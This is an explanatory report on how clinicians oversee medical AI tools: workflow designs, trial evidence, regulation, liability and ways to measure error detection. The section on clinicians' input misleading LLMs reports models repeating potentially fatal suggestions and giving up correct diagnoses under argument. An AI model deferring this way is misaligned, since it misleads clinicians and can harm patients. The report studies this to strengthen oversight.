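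In principle, practice on known failures can work better than a general warning to be careful, because it can make clinicians more suspicious only where suspicion is justified. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, and the clinician rejected 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Suppose that 30 of the errors fall in a recognizable group of 100 outputs, such as scans of patients with metal implants, and that greater suspicion raises the rejection rates to 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones.

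| | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30 | 95 |
| More suspicious of every output | 40 | 190 |
| More suspicious only in the group of 100 | 36 | 102 |

Clinicians who are suspicious of the AI in general catch ten more errors but make 95 more wrongful rejections, while those with targeted suspicion catch six more errors and make only seven more wrongful rejections. Targeting has this advantage only if the errors are concentrated in a group that clinicians can recognize and the hospital knows which group it is.

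*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested this kind of training on two tasks outside medicine. Software identified situations in which people should rely on an AI more or less, described them in words, and used examples to teach people to recognize them. The training improved accuracy when people looked for traffic lights in images, but a simpler version without those situations did not improve it significantly. People also relied on the AI 9% more after the full training. On multiple-choice questions, where the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, the training had no additional effect.

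In medicine, training clinicians to recognize an AI tool's strengths and weaknesses is still mostly a proposal. Gaube and colleagues suggested in 2021 that clinicians could start with a library of selected cases showing both, but said it was an open question how to do this in practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with a chatbot exercise. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to a general course, practice on their own tool's failures, or no training, and several months later count how many wrong and right outputs each group rejected.

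## Which changes to the workflow make AI safer to use?

Explanations, warnings and training are meant to change how clinicians treat an AI tool's answer. A hospital can also change when clinicians see the answer, or whether they see it.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the clinician sees before deciding | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI | The AI's answer | The clinician decides |
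| Clinician first | Clinician | Nothing from the AI at first, then its answer | The clinician keeps or changes the first answer |
| Parallel | Both, separately | Nothing from the AI | Another clinician or a meeting decides |
| Silent check | Clinician | An alert, but only if the AI finds a problem | The clinician changes the plan or dismisses the alert |
| Sorting | AI | Often the AI's score and marks | More clinicians look at the cases the AI finds suspicious |

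### AI first or clinician first

In the AI-first workflow, a doctor gives the case to an LLM, reads its diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then writes an answer. In the clinician-first workflow, the doctor writes an answer using ordinary references, gives the LLM the case and that answer, reads its response, and then keeps the answer or changes it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, using a version of GPT-4 with customized instructions. In both groups, the LLM could produce a table listing its diagnoses beside the physician's, with criticisms of each.

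Physicians averaged 85% when they used the LLM first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 8 points). The clinician-first group had averaged 75% before seeing the LLM's response, and the LLM alone averaged 87%. The LLM-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). They also took 10.5 minutes per case compared with 11.5, though this difference could also be due to chance.

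Everett's trial doesn't show which order is better for catching the LLM's mistakes, because the team planted no errors. When an LLM scores 87% and physicians score 75%, any arrangement that makes physicians follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. The results therefore don't refute Xu and colleagues' advice that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, though they seem to conflict with it. In the clinician-first group, the LLM's response improved the final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

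A drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's output is that they may defend their answer. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and then showed them an AI tool's marks. The doctors first answered "no" 339 times for X-rays that showed a small collapse. After the AI marked the collapse, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%) but not in the other 128. The AI was right on every image, so the experiment can't show whether answering first would have protected the doctors from a wrong mark. The 62% is also rough because about 30% of the survey answers were inconsistent with each other.

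The most demanding test of the clinician-first order, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), involved 660 real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a plan, and could revise it after receiving an LLM's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged both versions of the health worker's plan. For 491 patients, the physician did not know which version was which.

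The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection did not show a clear benefit either. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. These health workers had a three-year diploma, and physicians might have chosen better. Even so, drafting a plan first did not enable them to tell good advice from bad.

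Academic physicians who read only the written notes did prefer the revised plans. Many studies of AI in clinics rely on reviewers like these, who can't tell from a note what the clinician failed to ask or notice.

### When the clinician's answer misleads the LLM

Answering first has another drawback if the doctor then shows the answer to the LLM, which may repeat it. In Everett's trial, the LLM repeated all of the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second, even though it was instructed to disregard them. It also repeated all of the physician's next steps in 52% of the sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first.

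In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They gave LLMs 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. One version of the reasoning included the right diagnosis, and another omitted it and proposed some harmful next steps. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

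The misleading reasoning made the LLMs 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to list the right diagnosis. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it. Expert reasoning raised the average by 20.4 points, partly because the LLMs could copy the right diagnosis.

The LLMs also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. A doctor who received their own dangerous suggestion back might take it as independent support for the plan.

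Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored the lost accuracy in all three models tested, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%. This filter retained 73% of the helpful steps but requires running the LLM 20 times for each question.

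A simpler solution is for the doctor to write down an answer and withhold it until the LLM has answered from the case alone. That way, neither can influence the other's first answer. Everett's trial didn't test this combination, because the physicians either saw the LLM's answer first or sent it their own.

Arguing with the LLM afterwards is a poor way to settle a disagreement, because whether it changes its answer doesn't reliably show who is right. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when their own diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, they accepted it only about 27% of the time.

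### Parallel reading

In parallel reading, the AI and the clinicians judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and people review the disagreements. Breast screening already works much like this without AI. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may follow.

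*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which Dembrower and colleagues added AI to this process. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Two radiologists with the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

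This arrangement avoids a problem the NHS readers described earlier had, because radiologists who never see the AI's marks can't be reassured by a missing one. However, it saves no reading time and adds cases to the conference. Radiologists at the conference may also learn that only the AI flagged a mammogram, so they could still defer to the AI or dismiss its finding too readily.

Outside radiology, the proposal by Amoei and colleagues to send disagreements to a second clinician is similar, because clinicians would record their own judgment in every case before seeing the LLM's. In their example of 1,000 cases, described earlier, the second clinician would have to judge at least the 80 cases where only the first clinician is wrong and the 60 where only the LLM is, or 140 in total. Nobody would review a case in which the first clinician and the LLM gave the same wrong answer.

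### A silent check during the visit

A silent check runs in the background and interrupts only when it finds a problem. The largest test comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

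The second version runs automatically. Each time the clinician completes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the LLM, which returns a color. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

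Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. At first, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was similar among the other clinicians, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Clinicians apparently clicked to acknowledge alerts without acting on them, although some may not have received the alerts in time because the software was slow.

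Penda made the software faster and then began coaching. At each clinic, colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits, and managers told clinicians how they ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda sped up the software and coached its staff at nearly the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to the coaching.

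Independent physicians judged the errors by reading the notes from 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which amounts to one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several authors work there.

Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The LLM receives only what clinicians type, and Penda was ranking clinicians by whether the LLM rated their notes satisfactory. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. GPT-4.1, judging the same kinds of errors, found a larger drop in treatment errors (22%) than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that an LLM rates highly.

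A green light was also weak evidence that a plan was sound. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green light. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, which would make the colors look less informative than they were.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, Penda's clinicians spent about 47 minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the check also prevented other kinds of errors in that time.

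### The later Penda trial

A second trial, the Kenyan one that Ranji cited, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

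Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. Either way, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

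The notes did improve again, but the Nigerian study is a reason for caution about judging care from notes.

Individual patients may still have benefited. In a Michigan Public report (2026), a Penda clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart problem. Cases like this can be too rare to change the results of a trial with fewer than 10,000 patients.

Clinicians often failed to act on good alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because clinicians spent less time resolving alerts.

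Some harmful LLM advice also reached patient records. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and many of the same researchers reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda still used the version that gave feedback only on request. The LLM made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out only 42%. In 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes after seeing the LLM's feedback.

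Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the first version found no unsafe outputs. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, and a hospital that relies only on its own audit could underestimate the risk.

### Sorting cases in breast screening

AI risk scores can also determine how much human attention each case gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored every mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

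The trial randomized 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
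|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that sorting did not raise interval cancers by 20% or more. The trial achieved this, with a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The 12% reduction could be due to chance.

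Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules, which makes it less likely that the additional cancers were mostly harmless. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

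The sorting rule accounts for the 44% cut in reading workload mentioned earlier. If a share h of the mammograms gets two readings and the rest get one, the saving compared with reading everything twice is

(1 − h) / 2.

A 44% saving means h is about 12%, ignoring time spent in meetings. A program that already uses one reader would save nothing, because sorting would add readings.

Sorting has its own risk because a cancer with a low score gets one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. MASAI's overall results are reassuring about this risk, but a software update can change which cancers get a second reader. MASAI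 also can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks, because it introduced them together.

### One clinic day, two arrangements

This example compares a clinician-first arrangement with a silent check, using invented numbers. A doctor sees 20 patients for 12 minutes each, or 240 minutes in all, and makes a serious error in four of the initial plans.

In the clinician-first arrangement, the doctor spends a minute recording a diagnosis and plan for each patient, then a minute reading the AI's answer. The AI's answer differs from the doctor's for six patients, and each disagreement takes four minutes to resolve. With the silent check, the doctor works as usual and gets an alert for four patients, and each alert also takes four minutes.

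| | Clinician first | Silent check |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs the doctor checks | 20 | 4 |
| Recording an answer first | 20 min | 0 min |
| Reading the AI's answers | 20 min | Included below |
| Resolving disagreements or alerts | 24 min | 16 min |
| **Added time** | **64 min** | **16 min** |
| Doctor's errors that the AI points out | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Times the AI questions a sound plan | 3 | 2 |

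The clinician-first arrangement takes 48 more minutes, the length of four consultations, and gives the doctor a chance to correct one more error. If the clinic doesn't extend the day, the number of patients the doctor can see falls from 20 to about 16 with this arrangement, or 19 with the silent check.

The doctor could also keep to the schedule by rushing. Dismissing each alert in five seconds would take 20 seconds a day and correct nothing. Recording a vague first answer would also save time but leave little to compare with the AI's answer. Making people pause doesn't necessarily make them reconsider. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a technique meant to make medical students question their diagnoses did not reduce their errors.

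A clinic could use the slower arrangement only where an error would do the most harm. If the doctor answered first for the five riskiest patients and relied on the silent check for the other 15, this would add about 28 minutes, assuming disagreements and alerts were spread evenly. It would work best if the clinic could predict which patients were most likely to get a wrong plan. Amoei and colleagues suggest starting with rare, unusual and urgent cases, but nobody has tested that kind of sorting in general practice as thoroughly as MASAI tested it in screening.

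### Time, staffing and clinicians' part in design

None of these studies randomly varied how much time clinicians had for checking, so they can't show how much protected time is enough. But the Penda rollout suggests that acting on alerts takes time. Visits with few AI checks took about as long with the tool as without it, but as the number of checks rose, clinicians with the tool took increasingly longer than those without it and made fewer treatment errors. If a clinic introduces such a tool without allowing for the extra minutes, clinicians have to find them elsewhere.

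The arrangements also differ in the staff they need. Sorting suits a screening program with too few radiologists, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. Parallel reading needs a second clinician to settle disagreements, and a small clinic may not have one. An LLM may not be a good substitute. In the Nigerian study, the LLM's advice improved when it received the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved care and patients' outcomes.

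Clinicians at Penda helped find design faults that its technical team could easily have missed. Penda first intended to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained their plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories, so Penda made the rules more lenient. Staff who watched clinicians work found that the alerts were arriving late.

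Some faults remained. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, and Penda had to ask them to write them during it, because an alert about a medicine is of little use once the patient has collected it.

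## Who is responsible for a missed error, and how can a hospital measure detection?

American and European rules both rely on clinicians to review an AI tool's output, but neither sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. Experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor more harshly for missing something the AI found than for missing it when no AI was used. A hospital can measure how many errors its staff catch, but counting edits or overrides isn't enough.

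### The US test of independent review

Some decision support software reaches American clinicians without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes it from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. It dates from January 29 and replaced a version that was three weeks old.

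Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. It can't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It has to work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines. It has to support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

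In effect, the fourth criterion lets the clinician's check replace the government's review. Drug-interaction alerts and summaries for discharge papers can qualify as non-devices, but software that reads medical images is always a device. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it is based on and how it performed in testing, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. Some developers may need to run usability tests. None of this requires developers to show how many errors clinicians catch. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, many students opened the drug reference and still followed a false alert.

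The FDA also treats a list of options as leaving more to the clinician's judgment than a single directive, although it does not intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that lists are safer, because radiologists who saw a list missed more of GPT-4's errors.

For urgent decisions, the FDA does take automation bias into account. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion and remains a device. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

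The previous guidance, from 2022, also kept time-critical software under FDA oversight, but under the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's overall approach is unchanged, and it still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. The missing explanation matters in ordinary clinics, where a decision may not be urgent but the doctor has only a few minutes to make it.

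More changes may follow. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

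Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

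Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. The requirement for authority and support may help more, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. That was the position of the American nurses who could not correct a risk score they disagreed with.

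None of these oversight duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. An AI tool that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. The duties for these tools start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency patients, start on December 2, 2027.

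Tools already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private hospital that buys an image reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, though medical device law would still cover it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. This could apply to some public hospitals.

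The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organizations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The rules for medical devices could also change again. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

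### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

A patient harmed by a missed error may sue, but Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that courts have set few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. Researchers have used invented cases to study the question instead.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two such cases, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the AI's findings. The table gives the results for the brain bleed, from Bettelheim's article and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

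| What the participants read about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. An AI that agreed with the radiologist lowered the share siding with the patient much less than an AI that disagreed raised it. With at most about 260 people per version, the fall from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, but the rise to 73% is too large to be explained that way.

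Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. This is reasonable, because dismissing a flag is easier to defend if many of the tool's flags are false. A hospital that has measured its tool's error rate on its own patients may therefore be better able to defend its radiologists.

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team told 282 mock jurors that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it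 twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

If the two groups were equal in size, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reading from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, because the second version had both. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the result is about blame and doesn't show that a second reading catches more errors. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce liability when the AI itself misses the abnormality.

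Mock verdicts are not case law, and the participants judged short written cases without the expert witnesses and group deliberation of a real trial. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can influence those cases too.

### Blame for the hospital

Patients may blame the hospital as well as the doctor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. Participants also said they were more likely to complain and take legal action when AI was involved.

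Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes research comparing three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. The AI did the main task with limited oversight, produced an output for a physician to review, or contributed to an assessment that the physician also made independently. People blamed the hospital less under the third arrangement.

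The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process. This could reassure patients without making them safer, because a hospital can describe a hurried sign-off as collaboration. Like the mock-jury experiments, the study measured how people reacted to a description of a workflow, not how many errors the workflow prevents.

New California laws will also make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

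Many doctors expect to carry the responsibility themselves. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors said the clinician alone was responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and another 48% included the clinician among those responsible. None held the developer alone responsible. Parikh and Lexa cite a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility, and the same proportion wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

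### Deference and defensive refusal

These pressures can make a doctor follow a tool against their own judgment. Suppose a radiologist sees 100 flagged scans that look clear, and each has a 1% chance of containing a real bleed. Dismissing all the flags means missing about one bleed, and the record will show that the AI flagged it. Ordering a follow-up scan for every patient would find that bleed but would also mean about 99 unnecessary scans. The follow-ups may still be worthwhile if the bleed is dangerous enough, but fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist toward ordering them even when they aren't, and patients and insurers pay for them.

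Written records increase the pressure. Parikh and Lexa report that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist had dismissed.

The same fear can make doctors avoid the tool. In Bernstein's first experiment, more participants sided with the patient when the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed than when there was no AI. A doctor who expects to disagree with a tool could reduce that risk by never switching it on, but patients would lose whatever benefit it offers. Avoiding the tool may not protect doctors forever, because courts could come to expect them to use it once most of their colleagues do.

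In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy to seek legal protection for physicians who don't use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Legal protection for physicians would reduce the pressure on doctors to defer to AI, but if it were too broad, it could also protect a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct warning.

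The policy is also hard to reconcile with the association's other demands. In June, the AMA had called physician oversight essential whenever AI plays a part in patient care. If physicians insist on overseeing AI, patients can fairly expect them to answer for careless oversight. It is less fair to hold physicians responsible for errors they lacked the time or information to find. To distinguish these cases, a hospital needs to know how many errors careful clinicians catch under its working conditions.

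### What edit counts and acceptance rates leave out

To measure detection, a hospital must first keep the tool's raw output, the software version, what the clinician saw and the final record. If the software overwrites a draft when the clinician edits it, nobody can later tell which errors the clinician corrected. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals buying a tool to secure access to these logs and the right to run the tool silently on their own cases before clinicians see its output.

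Comparing the raw output with the final record shows what clinicians changed, but not whether the changes were right. As with AI-written notes, many edits have nothing to do with errors. Acceptance rates can also mislead. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit, which looks like agreement with the tool but is almost no evidence of whether its advice is good.

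The acceptance rate can also stay nearly the same while a tool gets worse. In the earlier example, a clinician rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the clinician accepts 87.5% of its outputs. If an update doubles the error rate to 10%, the clinician still accepts 85%, but missed errors double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 outputs.

### Reviewing accepted and rejected outputs

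A better method is to have experts judge a random sample of outputs, including ones that clinicians accepted, because every error that clinicians missed is among the accepted outputs. Many hospitals would start with the overrides instead, because they are fewer and the software already lists them.

Suppose clinicians receive 10,000 outputs in a month, accept 9,000 and override 1,000. Experts review 200 of each.

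| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the month | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs found in the sample | 6 (3%) | 80 (40%) |
| Estimated wrong outputs in the month | 270 missed | 400 caught |

The estimated detection rate is 400 / (400 + 270), or 60%. In the other 600 overrides, clinicians rejected correct outputs. There were about 9,330 correct outputs, so the false rejection rate is about 6%. These estimates weight the two samples differently because the experts reviewed one in five overrides but only one in 45 acceptances. Without weighting, the detection rate would be 80 / 86, or 93%, which is far too high.

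The estimate is still imprecise because it is based on only six missed errors. The true share of wrong outputs among the acceptances could plausibly be from 1.4% to 6.4%, which would put the detection rate between 41% and 76%. If the experts reviewed 1,000 acceptances and found 30 wrong outputs, the range for the detection rate would narrow to between 51% and 68%. These ranges don't include the smaller uncertainty about the overrides.

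The reviewers should judge each output before they learn what the clinician did with it, or they may anchor on the clinician's decision. They can use later test results to decide whether the output was wrong, but they should use only what was available at the time to decide whether the clinician should have noticed. To check notes, they also need a recording or another independent account of the visit. If the tool raises alerts, the sample has to include patients it didn't flag. Reviewers should also check that the clinician's correction was right.

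Amoei and colleagues propose a related audit before a hospital adopts an LLM. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan for each case, the hospital runs a fixed version of the LLM on the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard set in advance. The hospital then repeats the audit with clinicians using the LLM, because the first stage shows only which errors they could catch. In their example, described earlier, clinicians working alone were right in 60 of the 75 cases the LLM got wrong. If they corrected only 45 of the 75 errors when using the LLM, they would have missed at least 15 that they could have caught.

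Hospitals need large samples to study serious errors. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, a hospital has to review about 1,000 cases to expect to find ten such cases. Amoei and colleagues regard this sample as the minimum for finding them at all, and too small for a precise estimate of how often they occur.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can avoid much of the argument about what was wrong by planting the errors itself. It should plant them in records of invented patients or copies of old records, in a test version of the software, so that none can reach a real patient.

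Suppose ten clinicians each review 50 outputs, five of which contain a planted error. Together they catch 30 of the 50 errors, so the detection rate is 60%. The hospital can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval runs from 46% to 72%. The clinicians may therefore be catching fewer than half of such errors or nearly three quarters.

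| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The formula assumes that each error is an independent test, but five errors reviewed by the same clinician aren't fully independent, since a careful clinician will tend to catch more of them than a careless one. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one clinician's results, 50 errors provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 44–74%.

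Small tests are poor at showing whether a change has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, a hospital would need about 350 planted errors before the change and 350 after it. Several hospitals with the same tool could share the work.

How often clinicians reject correct outputs also matters. If the ten clinicians reject 45 of the 450 correct outputs, their false rejection rate is 10%, with an interval of about 8% to 13%. Without this figure, a hospital might mistake general suspicion for skill at finding errors.

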